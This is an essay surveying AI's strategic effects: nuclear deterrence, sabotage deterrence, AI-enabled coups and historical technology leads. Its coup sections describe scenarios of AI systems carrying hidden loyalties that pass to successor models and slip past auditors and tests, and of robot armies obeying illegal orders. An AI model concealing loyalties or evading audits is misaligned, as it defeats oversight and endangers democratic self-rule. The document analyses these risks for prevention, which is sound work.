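Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. A country has a secure second strike if enough of its weapons would survive any attack to do unacceptable damage in return. Fearon argues that this is why a small, poor state can now be safe from invasion by a superpower, and that swarms of AI-guided drones wouldn't change that. To dominate a nuclear rival, the country leading in AI would have to destroy all the rival's weapons, block the launch order, or shoot down the missiles.

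Missile submarines, which can each carry up to 200 warheads, are the hardest to find. Seawater blocks radar, the search area is tens of millions of square miles, and nuclear submarines are quiet enough that they sometimes collide with each other. AI might combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites. Pimpale describes satellites that would use radar to spot a moving submarine's wake and, in clear weather, lasers to find submarines up to 200 metres down. Underwater drones would then follow them. The defender could jam the sensors, play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or keep its fleet close to home. Tom Stefanick, whose research Winter-Levy cites, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

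Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. AI is good at spotting such trucks in satellite images, and even a rough location would help, because the attacker could bombard a smaller area. But the defender can respond without advanced AI by hanging netting over roads, building dummy trucks and driving the real ones faster.

An attack on communications might not prevent retaliation. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that its forces would retaliate even if its leaders were dead.

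A missile shield would have less than half an hour to track possibly hundreds of warheads moving at 20 times the speed of sound and to tell them from decoys. According to Winter-Levy, the US is talking about spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Pimpale proposes making interceptors much cheaper. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the country with the shield loses a spending race. It would win if interceptors cost $100,000, but that would take a hundredfold fall in price, and the tenfold fall he forecasts would only make the two prices equal. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a nuclear torpedo, which Russia is developing, or a smuggled bomb.

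The attacker has to succeed everywhere at once. The table shows the chance of destroying every launcher if each attack succeeds or fails independently.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 50 | Chance of destroying all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | Less than 0.01% |
| 99% | About 60% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 82% |

In practice the attacks wouldn't be independent. A single type of decoy that fooled the AI could save many launchers, while a security flaw could expose them all. An attacker couldn't find out beforehand whether the plan would work, because nobody can test it in full.

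Most of the defender's countermeasures are simple, but some take years. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, a 2025 analysis of defence planning, gives the example of the US Navy's new Columbia-class submarine. Builders started the first in 2020 and expect to finish it in 2031. If AI greatly accelerated weapons research, an attacker might have several new ways of finding submarines before a defender had replaced its fleet. Lalwani and Winter-Levy accept that very fast progress could open dangerous windows of this kind. The 1960s to the 1980s offer a partial precedent. The US was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea, but it was never able to find them all. An attacker with a short window would also have to trust an untested plan almost immediately. So nuclear retaliation will probably survive gradual progress in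 AI, and the argument that it won't survive depends on progress so fast that the defender can't respond.

Better engineering can't settle how much damage is acceptable. Many academics hold that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, since the remaining 10% could devastate the US. American policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing twenty, and has therefore considered it worth a great deal of effort to limit the loss. Leaders may also care about deaths on the other side. American leaders didn't attack the Soviet Union while they had a nuclear monopoly, partly because they thought the public wouldn't tolerate it. Pimpale thinks precise, low-yield weapons could reduce such deaths from millions to tens of thousands, a number he believes governments would accept in a war.

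### Would rivals wait?

A rival might attack because it believed, even wrongly, that the leader was about to become unbeatable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to compare an AI race with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than V*:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is a loss that the attacker suffers either way. If D is 100 and I is 1, the prize must be worth about 12 to justify a strike when π is 90%, but 910 when π is 10%. Fear of retaliation therefore makes both sides wait. Nobody has that reason to wait in the paper's AI race, because the paper assumes that the winner dominates the loser completely. If the loser could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, that assumption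 is false and waiting is much safer.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives other reasons to doubt that a state would attack a rival's AI project. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a project, and the US and China both have nuclear weapons. But the US risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a visible intelligence explosion could seem just as threatening. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

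Preparations for war could be dangerous even if nobody intended to attack. A country that feared it couldn't retaliate after a nuclear attack might let junior commanders launch missiles or drive its missile trucks faster, and either change would make accidents more likely. Horowitz expects nuclear states to take fewer risks with AI the more confident they are that their weapons would survive an attack. If so, an American effort to make China's weapons vulnerable would make China more likely to automate them dangerously.

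### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang think the threat of attack might keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals could sabotage the project, for instance by cyberattack, and each state would hold back because it knew this. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a situation that may soon exist and ways to keep it stable, and that they aren't calling for attacks.

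For this to work, states have to see what their rivals are doing. American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues that there will probably be no equivalent way to detect a breakthrough in AI. A better training method is hard to see even when the data centre using it is easy to spot. A state could therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

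Sabotage would also have to stop a project without starting a war. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough, and Pimpale thinks direct attacks on data centres or researchers would probably lead to war. Pimpale also thinks sabotage would work only if it came early, since a leader that was far enough ahead would already have trained the AI it needed. But the evidence of danger would be weakest early on, so a state would have to act on a forecast. Nuclear deterrence doesn't require this, because a state can wait until someone attacks.

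### Reassuring a rival

Patell and Guest consider a gentler approach, in which the US tries to convince its adversaries that it wouldn't threaten their survival even if it could. But an aggressive state would make the same promise, and would keep it only if the penalty for breaking it were at least as large as the gain, which might be enormous. Spending money in advance to show good intentions wouldn't help, because an aggressive state would have even more reason to spend it than a peaceful one. Officials also get replaced, and their intentions might change once they had overwhelming power.

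Some measures would be possible soon. American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could get more say over first strikes and better oversight of secret weapons programmes. Patell and Guest also suggest more speculative ideas, such as keeping many of the US's AI chips in a country that would seize or destroy them if the US broke its promise, or building weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack. They admit that Washington would be very unlikely to agree to these ideas today.

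They conclude that reassurance would be difficult if rivals were sure that the US would gain a decisive advantage and use it against them, but much more feasible if rivals were unsure. Suppose, for example, that a rival considers subjugation ten times as bad as a preventive war. It then has reason to attack if it puts the chance of subjugation above 10%. Suppose it also sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the US would then get it, and a 50% chance that the US would abuse it. The overall chance of subjugation is 12.5%, so the rival has reason to attack. If American promises reduced the chance of abuse to 30%, the overall chance would fall to 7.5%, and the rival would no longer have reason to attack.

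Government support for a national champion could make it harder to reassure China. Chinese military researchers treated the success of DeepMind's Go-playing program as a sign of American state power, although a company had built it. The Cairo Review warns that if Washington treats frontier AI only as an asset to deny to China, Beijing will see every link between the government and a lab as evidence of containment.

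### Does the race defeat itself?

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the assumptions behind a US race to superintelligence also imply that racing is dangerous. Supporters of a race usually assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, a rival would have reason to attack before it lost. Developers in a hurry might also lose control of their systems, and whoever controlled the winning system could threaten democracy at home. The paper concludes that the US and its rival face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer joint restraint but races because it fears that the other will. Cooperation would then serve both countries if they could find a way to trust each other.

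These assumptions imply that a race would be dangerous, but not that racing would be worse than holding back, because a country that held back might lose to one that didn't. A government that wanted to dominate the other wouldn't have joint restraint as its first choice. Trust would also be hard to establish, since each country would need to know that the other had no secret AI systems.

Suppose racing reduces the chance of domination by a rival by r percentage points but raises the chance of war or loss of control by d points. If war or loss of control is K times as bad as domination by a rival, racing does more harm than good when K × d is greater than r. With r at 20 and d at 5, racing looks worthwhile if K is 2 but reckless if K is 10.

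The sizes of r and d are matters of fact, though nobody knows them. K depends on values, so two people who agree on every forecast can still disagree about whether to race. Aschenbrenner, who thinks freedom is at stake, has reason to choose a low K. Rendall and colleagues fear human extinction, which suggests a high K. They also believe that China isn't yet determined to race to superintelligence, and if they are right, r is smaller than advocates of a race suppose. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive, r is close to zero whatever China does, because even a rival that won the race couldn't dominate a nuclear-armed country.

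## How control of AI could put a country under the rule of a few

Nuclear weapons may protect a country from a foreign power with better AI, but not from whoever controls the best AI at home. Laws and courts give its people some protection, as does any ruler's need for others to help run the country.

### Why rulers need other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders, and workers to produce goods and pay taxes. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue that this need for people spreads power through society, because any of them can refuse. The same need limits private organisations. According to Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* (80,000 Hours, last updated December 2025), the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs 1.5 million.

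Between 1950 and 2010, military officers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups. In the AXRP podcast interview *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson uses Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how they did it. Most soldiers don't want to fight each other, so they back whoever they expect to win. Plotters occupy the radio station, announce that the army is with them, and hope nobody contradicts them. Sixty troops removed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out Ghana's 1981 coup. Such coups almost never happen in established democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

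An executive coup is slower, with an elected leader filling the courts and the legislature with supporters until neither will stop him. Venezuela was a fairly healthy democracy for decades, but most observers considered it authoritarian by 2020. Such a leader still needs police and officials to cooperate, and has to offer them some justification.

The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is that one of them will expose it. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. With ten people, the chance that nobody does so is about 90%. With 500 people, it is less than 1%. Replacing 490 of the 500 with obedient machines would bring it back to about 90%. Copies of one AI model, however, would all tend to make the same choice. A robot army running on that model might all refuse an illegal order or all obey it, depending on how its makers had trained it.

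*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether AI that controls dangerous weapons can leave room for human disobedience. It predicts that military leaders will conclude that machines, being faster and perhaps cheaper, should replace human operators. It also suggests that countries might be safer if they insisted that their enemies keep humans in charge.

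### Machines that obey the person in charge

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three dangers, all of which assume AI that is better than top human experts at tasks such as weapons design, hacking and strategy. Experts disagreed about when such AI would exist, but many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years.

The first danger is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to the head of an institution. In one scenario, tension with a rival country leads an army to buy robot soldiers in a hurry. The head of state insists that, as commander-in-chief, he should be able to give them orders. The developers train the robots to obey both him and the law, without settling which takes priority. As a result, the robots will follow his illegal orders in some circumstances.

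Davidson finds this plausible because each step can look normal. Military drones have never checked whether an order was lawful, since that is the human operator's job. The US Constitution was clearly meant to limit the president's control of the army, but its drafters didn't have robots in mind, and Davidson isn't confident that its text would forbid a robot army loyal to the president. Even if only 10% of the robots obeyed the plotter and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis, he would probably win.

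A general could do the same if he commanded the robots. A lab's chief executive could start inside the company by replacing senior engineers with AI that follows any legal instruction, however unethical.

To take control of a country through AI, a head of state would have to win a public argument against the legislature, the courts and the press, and AI companies would have to supply the systems. This is unlikely in a healthy democracy, though less so during a war scare. Armed forces also tend to adopt new technology slowly, but Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that this makes her more worried, because an army that changes slowly for years and then rushes has little practice at vetting what it buys.

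A leader could also gain a great deal of power without robots. Governments have many legal powers that they lack the staff to use. If AI could do officials' work cheaply, a leader could enforce minor rules against opponents, watch far more people, and do without employees who might refuse an order or tell a journalist about it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that automated administration would take away officials' discretion over vast numbers of decisions. Replacing staff would be especially dangerous in bodies that check the government, such as electoral commissions.

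### Loyalties hidden by a system's makers

The second danger is an AI system that appears to serve its owner but secretly works for someone else. An executive at a leading lab is the most likely to try this, though an official, a senior employee or a foreign government might too. In Forethought's outline, AI systems inside the lab pass the hidden loyalty on to their successors, and the army or the government eventually buys one of those successors. The executive could then take control at any time.

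The lab's own staff would have to miss what was happening, unless AI had already replaced them. Outside auditors and military inspectors would have to miss it too, which could happen if the lab gave them too little access or if their own AI was much weaker than the lab's. If one lab were far enough ahead, perhaps nobody else could check its work.

By April 2025, researchers had shown that they could train a model to hide its aims, but the deception was basic and easy to detect. Both concealment and detection will improve, and Forethought doesn't claim to know which will have the advantage.

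Davidson described several obstacles to a plot to give AI hidden loyalties on the podcast AXRP. A plotter couldn't be sure what tests other people would invent, and one devised five years later might expose an old model. A real army would also use hundreds of different AI systems, and other contractors would review the designs. The host, Daniel Filan, added that an executive who knew AI could hide its loyalties should worry that it was hiding some from him. Davidson replied that the lab might have better tests than anyone outside it, but he accepted that a plotter would need to spread the system widely and that an executive who feared losing control of it would hesitate to do so. A president who openly demanded loyalty would avoid the risk of exposure that an executive with a hidden plan faces at every stage.

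### Keeping the best AI for oneself

The third danger is that a few people have AI far better than everyone else's. This could happen if fewer labs remain at the frontier. Rising training costs could push some labs out, the first lab to automate its research might get far ahead of the others, and a government might merge the labs for security reasons.

Access could also narrow to a few people inside a lab. Companies already use new models for months before releasing them. As models become more dangerous, labs will probably restrict them further, but a chief executive could demand an exemption to work faster, and a head of state could demand one on grounds of national security. Once AI did the research, most human researchers would no longer need access. Few people would then know what the best model could do, and when Forethought was writing, companies did not have to disclose their internal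 models' capabilities.

Someone with exclusive access to frontier AI might hack the army's robots, many of which could have the same flaws if the same AI had designed them. In another scenario, a company uses its AI to raise trillions of dollars and build factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break the company up, its chief executive orders the robots to make tiny drones and uses them against key officials. Amadori and colleagues call such sudden seizures of power "snap coups". For the company's coup to work, rival labs would have to be far behind, and the government would have to misunderstand what the factories could produce until it was too late.

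Exclusive access would also help a leader in ordinary politics, by providing better campaign messages, legal arguments and advice on whom to make deals with. Davidson thinks AI may become good at persuasion before political strategy, because its training includes many conversations that show what persuades people but much less direct evidence of which plans work.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting, argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that people will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already need it to find and fix flaws before attackers use AI to exploit them. When she wrote in June, the leading companies were within a few months of each other. If AI greatly accelerated research, a lead of a few months could become a gap in capability so large that nothing but the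 leader's own AI could defend against it. With Anthropic's model as her example, she writes that people might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude."

The police and the army would then depend on one company. If its AI were loyal to the chief executive, the effect would be the same as if foreign double agents ran the government. The company could also keep its best AI for itself and use it to develop weapons.

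Cotra says her scenario requires AI progress much faster than a doubling every four months. One of her readers thought it much more likely that the government would partly or fully nationalise the labs. The president's staff might then decide whom the AI obeyed, so the danger would come from the government instead of a company.

### Elections that decide little

Hadshar now puts more weight than Davidson on slower changes that don't involve a coup. In the future she described to 80,000 Hours, the US still holds elections. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates, with help from AI systems that favour the technology companies. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete to offer the most generous state payments. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and what the country invests in, but voters are getting richer and see little reason to object.

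Fear of China drives much of an invented scenario in her 80,000 Hours article. The US government puts all American AI development under a council of officials and lab executives. The leading company gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. A few years later, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president wants to stop the leading company from merging with a competitor, but the council's economic models forecast that China would then overtake the US, and the proposal fails. The company's AI is subtly favouring its maker, and nobody else has models good enough to detect the bias.

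People would have to fail to see what was happening, or fail to act together. Hadshar's interviewer doubted this, citing a study that found most people still get their news from mainstream sources and are harder to mislead than many assume. Hadshar replied that people will increasingly learn about the world through AI assistants. She also worries more about journalists and judges, who may need AI to keep up, than about the average voter. She admits that this is the least studied part of her argument.

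### Would a government still need its citizens?

Countries that live off oil or diamonds often treat their people badly, a pattern economists call the resource curse. A government that depends on income tax has a selfish reason to keep its people healthy, educated and employed, while one that sells oil has much less reason to do so. Drago argues in *The Intelligence Curse* that AI could do the same to every country. If their money came from AI instead of people's work, states and companies would get no return on schools, wages or unemployment benefits, and would stop paying for them.

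Norway is the obvious counterexample, since it has a lot of oil and is a healthy democracy. Hadshar offers two explanations, though one country can't show which is right. Norway may have been safe because its democratic institutions were already strong when the oil money arrived, which would be good news for today's democracies. Or it may have been safe because oil provides only about 30% of its revenue, compared with roughly 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea (the percentages are her recollections). That would be bad news, because she expects nearly all revenue to come from AI eventually.

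Citizens would also lose the ability to strike. Today, a government that cancelled an election would risk strikes and unrest that could ruin the economy. If machines did all the work and made up the army, people might be furious but unable to do anything about it. Hadshar expects governments to share some of the wealth, but she considers a state payment a weaker protection than a job, because the state can stop paying.

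Pensioners and unemployed people can vote without producing anything, which is some evidence that people could keep their political power if AI replaced their work. The evidence is limited, because pensioners vote in countries where most adults still work, so the government can't ignore the public as a whole. Hadshar agrees that people value democracy for its own sake, but she doesn't want to depend on those values lasting, particularly if AI shapes what people read.

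The loss of leverage might not come soon. If AI takes over office work before robots can do manual work, manual workers could become more valuable for a while. Hadshar hopes people will use any such period to strengthen their institutions.

### Who would stop it?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power alone doesn't prove that a catastrophe would follow. A convincing account also has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the usual ways of correcting it fail.

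An AI lab would currently find it hard to overthrow a government, because companies depend on the state for land, electricity and the legal right to their property. Davidson knows of no weapons manufacturer that has used its own products to stage a coup. American fruit companies helped to arrange coups in the "banana republics", but those were poor countries. Davidson thinks arms companies haven't tried because they would need soldiers, who are loyal to the law, and because armies buy from several suppliers. AI could remove both obstacles if robots replaced the soldiers and one lab's AI designed most of the weapons. By then the state might also rely on the lab for its revenue or its defence. Until that happens, a government can cut off a lab's power supply or arrest its executives.

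Competition between labs is another safeguard. Davidson thinks two independent labs would provide much of the benefit. Each could check the other's models for hidden loyalties, and an army could let one lab's AI control a robot and give the other's the power to shut it down. This works only if neither lab is far ahead and they don't collude. It does little to stop a head of state who demands obedient systems from every supplier, or a group of executives who rule together.

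Courts and armies might resist. The military has already shown some reluctance when President Trump wanted its help to deter protests. But courts rely on other people to enforce their rulings, and soldiers can't refuse orders if robots have replaced them. Almost everyone would be worse off under the rule of a few, including most of today's rich and powerful, so a broad coalition ought to form against it. Hadshar gives several reasons why it might not. Events could move too fast, people might be preoccupied with war or unemployment, and an unusual seizure of power might be hard to distinguish from ordinary corruption. The people best able to object might also be getting so rich that they choose not to.

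Perhaps no lab will ever have a large enough lead to seize power. AI might reach a limit in skills such as persuasion, or competitors might catch up quickly. Either would rule out the scenarios of the company with a secret drone factory and Cotra's company that nobody else can defend against. A president could still have an obedient robot army, because he could buy the robots from several equally good companies. The slow route doesn't need one dominant lab either. A sudden company takeover is therefore the most speculative danger, and a leader's abuse of AI that he has openly bought is the least speculative.

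Davidson guessed a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the US and called the number "very made up". He imagined two uncertain steps with a probability of about 40% each, which gives 16% for both. He also wondered whether to raise his estimate because either a company or a president could stage a coup.

Past dictatorships have ended, often because of foreign rivals, revolts or the dictator's death. A ruler with AI soldiers and workers would have less to fear from a revolt, and AI could go on enforcing his wishes after he died. *The AI Risk Spectrum* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, speaking of "infinitely stable dictatorships". Hadshar distrusts claims that such a regime would last forever, but she thinks even ten years of it would be worth preventing.

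### A company or a government?

A head of state and a lab executive would start with different advantages.

| | Head of state | Chief executive of a leading lab |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Commands the army and much of the government | None outside the company |
| Access to the best AI | Has to demand it or take it | Already has it |
| Need for secrecy | Can claim to be acting lawfully | Has to hide the plan until late |
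| Main checks | Courts, legislature, elections | Board, employees, rivals, government |
| Precedents | Venezuela and other executive coups | None in a powerful country |

A chief executive who tried to seize power would face harder technical problems than a head of state, but weaker institutions. Davidson thinks few of the checks on a chief executive work well in practice. Hadshar finds that people disagree about whether they would rather have Google or the US government as dictator of the world. Some choose Google because they think it would be more competent, and others choose the government because it has stronger checks. She doesn't think there is a clear answer.

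Davidson considers executive coups most likely in countries such as China and Russia, where the leader has already removed most of the checks on their power. This gives people in democracies a reason to want their own side to lead in AI. But a coup in the leading democracy would give that lead to a dictator, who could also harm other countries by stopping the country's AI companies from competing on price abroad, or by using a military lead to dominate them.

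Measures against one danger can increase the other. Government oversight of labs makes a company coup harder, but it also gives officials more opportunity to abuse the labs' AI. Audits for hidden loyalties have the same problem. Hadshar imagines a well-meaning company that secretly keeps the ability to switch off its systems if the government misuses them, and an audit that finds every hidden loyalty would expose this safeguard too. Conversely, a company that can refuse the government's orders, as Anthropic did in 2026, limits what the government can do but leaves an important public decision to unelected executives.

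Merging the labs into a single national project could give the same few people both legal authority and the best AI, and would leave no independent lab good enough to check their systems. Forethought acknowledges that a single project might reduce the pressure to race, spend more on safety and protect model weights better. Davidson thinks a very carefully designed project could even be safer than the present arrangement, which constrains the labs so little, though he would prefer several well-regulated labs. A government can support a lab with contracts and chips without merging it with its competitors, but this support creates the same danger if it leaves only one lab at the frontier.

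## History and statistics on technology leads and state-backed firms

No country has yet had an AI lead that would test premise 2, the claim that most of the power goes to whoever leads. But earlier technologies gave some countries enormous leads, and we know what those countries achieved with them. The long record of governments backing their own firms also bears on premise 4.

### Four years with the only bomb

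The US tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. In between, the US could have used nuclear weapons against anyone without fear of nuclear retaliation. This monopoly is about as close as any country has come to a decisive strategic advantage.

The US benefited from its monopoly on nuclear weapons. Japan surrendered within days of the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, although historians still argue about how much the Soviet declaration of war contributed. The US cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947 and still promised to defend Western Europe. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, and Soviet forces never shot down the planes supplying the city.

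The US monopoly on nuclear weapons didn't stop Stalin from blockading Berlin or imposing communist governments on Eastern Europe. He also rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which the US would have given up its bombs only after an international authority had taken control of everyone's nuclear work. In China, the communists won the civil war.

One reason is that the US had very few bombs. It had about nine in mid-1946 and 13 a year later, and a crew needed around two days to assemble one. American planners doubted that so few would stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. By mid-1949 the US had about 170, but its monopoly was almost over. American intelligence had thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was 1953. It didn't know that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, had given Moscow the design, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy of it.

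An AI lead might be easier to use than a lead in nuclear weapons, because a lab can run as many copies of a model as its chips allow, while every new bomb needed more uranium or plutonium. But an AI lead would probably be just as easy to steal.

The bomb also changed who held power inside the US. A 1946 law gave the federal government ownership of all material that could fuel a bomb and made most nuclear research secret. In 1948, Truman's government decided that only the president could order the use of nuclear weapons. The president still has that sole authority more than 75 years later, although the US lead over other countries lasted four years.

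### Britain's industrial lead

Britain's lead lasted much longer. Its industrial lead was decisive against countries that were very far behind, but not against those that had begun to industrialise. In 1860 Britain had about 2% of the world's people and produced roughly half of the world's iron and coal. Steam gunboats helped it defeat China in the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842, and it ruled India throughout the 19th century. It never gained such control over France, Russia or the US, and when it fought Russia in the Crimea in the 1850s, it needed France as an ally.

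Britain also tried to stop its technology from spreading, which Davidson thought a country would have to do to outgrow the world. It banned skilled craftsmen from emigrating until 1824 and banned the export of many machines until 1843. Samuel Slater evaded the law in 1789 by memorising the design of cotton-spinning machinery and sailing to the US. By 1913 the US made about 32% of the world's manufactured goods, Germany 15% and Britain 14%.

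### Inventing a technology and spreading it

One common theory of how the US overtook Britain, the first country to industrialise, is that a country rises by dominating a few new industries while they are growing fastest. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who writes that great powers have become dominant through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors." On this view, a country should concentrate on the frontier and keep others away from it.

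Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disagrees. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the most important factor is how widely a country adopts general-purpose technologies, which almost every industry can use, as with electricity. He compares the two theories across three industrial revolutions.

| Period | What happened | Industries that usually get the credit | What Ding emphasises |
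|---|---|---|---|
| First industrial revolution | Britain pulled ahead of France and the Netherlands | Cotton textiles | Iron machinery and mechanisation across the economy |
| Second | The US and Germany overtook Britain | Chemicals, steel and electrical goods | Machine tools and interchangeable parts, which spread furthest in the US |
| Third | Japan challenged the US but didn't overtake it | Consumer electronics and computer chips | Computers, which American industry adopted more widely |

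The theories make different predictions, so Ding can check each case against both. If leading industries matter most, a country should benefit early, through invention, and its growth should come from a few industries. If diffusion matters most, the benefits should arrive decades later and appear across many industries. In the ChinaTalk interview *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding says machine-making spread slowly through Britain, and thinks this spread did more than the fast-growing cotton industry to put Britain ahead.

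Japan is the most useful case for AI because it contradicts the leading-industries theory. In the 1980s, American policymakers feared that Japan's dominance in electronics and semiconductors would make it the world's leading economic power (Wellisz 2024, *Tomorrow's Electricity*). Japan did dominate several of those industries, but it never overtook the US.

Ding's explanation is that a country needs to educate many competent engineers who can adapt a new technology to ordinary businesses, and that these engineers matter more than a few brilliant inventors. American colleges trained large numbers of mechanical engineers in the late nineteenth century and were later quick to set up computer science departments. Ding also uses statistics from many countries to test whether those with better software education adopted computers more widely.

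In terms of Sytsma's model, Ding argues that past leads came mostly from how widely a country uses a technology (Δz) and much less from how good its best version is (Δx). If that holds for AI, a government should worry less about which lab has the best model and more about whether hospitals and factories can use a good one. Ding told The Wire China that political leaders fixate on the wrong things in AI, and that the US is better than China at spreading technology. A protected champion could even do harm if it charged its own country's businesses monopoly prices.

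Three revolutions are a small sample, and it is easier to recognise a general-purpose technology a century later than at the time. Ding's theory is also about economic growth over decades, so it doesn't rule out a short military advantage. The biggest doubt is whether adopting AI will require so many engineers. If AI systems could redesign a factory's software and train its staff, adoption might take months, and the country with the best model might also use AI most.

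### Carmakers and aircraft

In the early 1960s, Japan was about to open its market to foreign cars. Officials at the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) thought the country's carmakers were too small to survive. They drew up a plan to sort the companies into a few groups, encourage mergers and keep newcomers out. In 1963 they backed a bill that would have given them more power over industry.

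Honda made motorcycles at the time. Its founder, Soichiro Honda, objected loudly that the government had no right to tell him what to build, and he rushed a small truck and a sports car to market in 1963 so that the company would already be a carmaker if the bill passed. The bill never passed, and Honda went on to become one of the world's largest car companies. In 1982 it became the first Japanese company to build cars in the US.

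MITI's plan could have shut out Honda, one of Japan's best companies, and people often cite this as evidence that officials can't pick winners. But Honda also benefited from industrial policy, because Japan shielded its carmakers from imports and foreign investors for years. That policy may have worked partly because MITI failed to end competition among the carmakers.

Airbus is the clearest success. France and West Germany set it up in 1970, when American companies dominated the airliner market, and Britain and Spain later joined. The governments lent it much of the cost of developing each aircraft, and Airbus had to repay the loans only if the aircraft sold. Its first model sold badly for several years. In 2003, after more than three decades of support, it delivered more airliners than Boeing for the first time. The World Trade Organization later ruled that both Airbus and Boeing had received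 illegal subsidies.

Airbus entered a market that others dominated, so state backing for it increased competition. Airlines could buy from Boeing instead, so Airbus had to build aircraft they wanted. Britain and France also paid for Concorde, which impressed engineers but found no buyers except their own national airlines. The same governments backed both projects at about the same time, so Airbus's success doesn't show that they knew how to choose successful projects.

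*Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan* (2024) uses Boeing as its example of a national champion that went wrong. Khan recalls that a White House adviser in the 1990s called the company a "de facto national champion". In 1997 the government let it buy McDonnell Douglas, the only other American maker of airliners. Khan says Boeing then innovated more slowly, cut its skilled workforce and spent less than Airbus on research. She adds that the Chinese government made orders for Boeing planes depend on American policy, such as whether the US held off sending warships into the Taiwan Strait. If a champion wants to sell to a rival country, that country can use the champion to influence the government backing it.

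*Lina Khan's Defective Critique of Boeing as "National Champion"*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, replies that Khan ignores the economics of the industry. Developing an airliner is so expensive that the world market has usually supported only about two makers. If so, blocking the merger might only have delayed McDonnell Douglas's exit. Boeing also had a strong competitor in Airbus throughout its decline, so a lack of competition can't be the whole explanation. Training costs may likewise leave room for only a few AI labs, whatever governments do.

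### Subsidies for one firm or for many

Stories about individual companies can't show what would have happened without state support. In *Industrial Policy and Competition*, Aghion, Cai and colleagues (2015) instead analyzed data on all medium and large manufacturing firms in China from 1998 to 2007. They excluded firms with any foreign ownership or majority state ownership, which left about 1.07 million of the roughly 1.5 million yearly records.

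They wanted to know whether government support worked better when it preserved competition. Their measure of success was productivity, meaning how much a firm produced from given amounts of labour, capital and materials. For each industry in each city, they calculated how evenly the government had spread its support:

Spread = 1 − (s1² + s2² + s3² + ...)

Each s is one firm's share of the support. The spread is 0 if a single firm gets everything and 0.9 if ten firms get a tenth each. For each firm, the economists left out its own support, so that a government's habit of rewarding successful firms wouldn't distort the result.

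| Type of support | Gain in productivity if spread rises from 0 to 1 | Gain from a typical difference in spread (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidies | 3.1% to 4.1% | 1.0% to 1.4% |
| Tax holidays | 8.6% to 10.3% | 1.7% to 2.0% |
| Cheap loans | 5.7% to 8.5% | 1.2% to 1.6% |

Subsidies did more good when they went mainly to young firms. The full effect of spreading subsidies rose to about 10% with a measure that gave young firms more weight.

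Subsidies were associated with higher productivity where governments spread them among competitors. Aghion and colleagues also tested whether aiming subsidies at industries that were already competitive, as shown by thin profit margins, helped. The estimated effect is close to zero and not statistically significant, although the abstract suggests that this targeting did help. Tariffs that protected competitive industries were associated with 2% to 4% lower productivity in most estimates.

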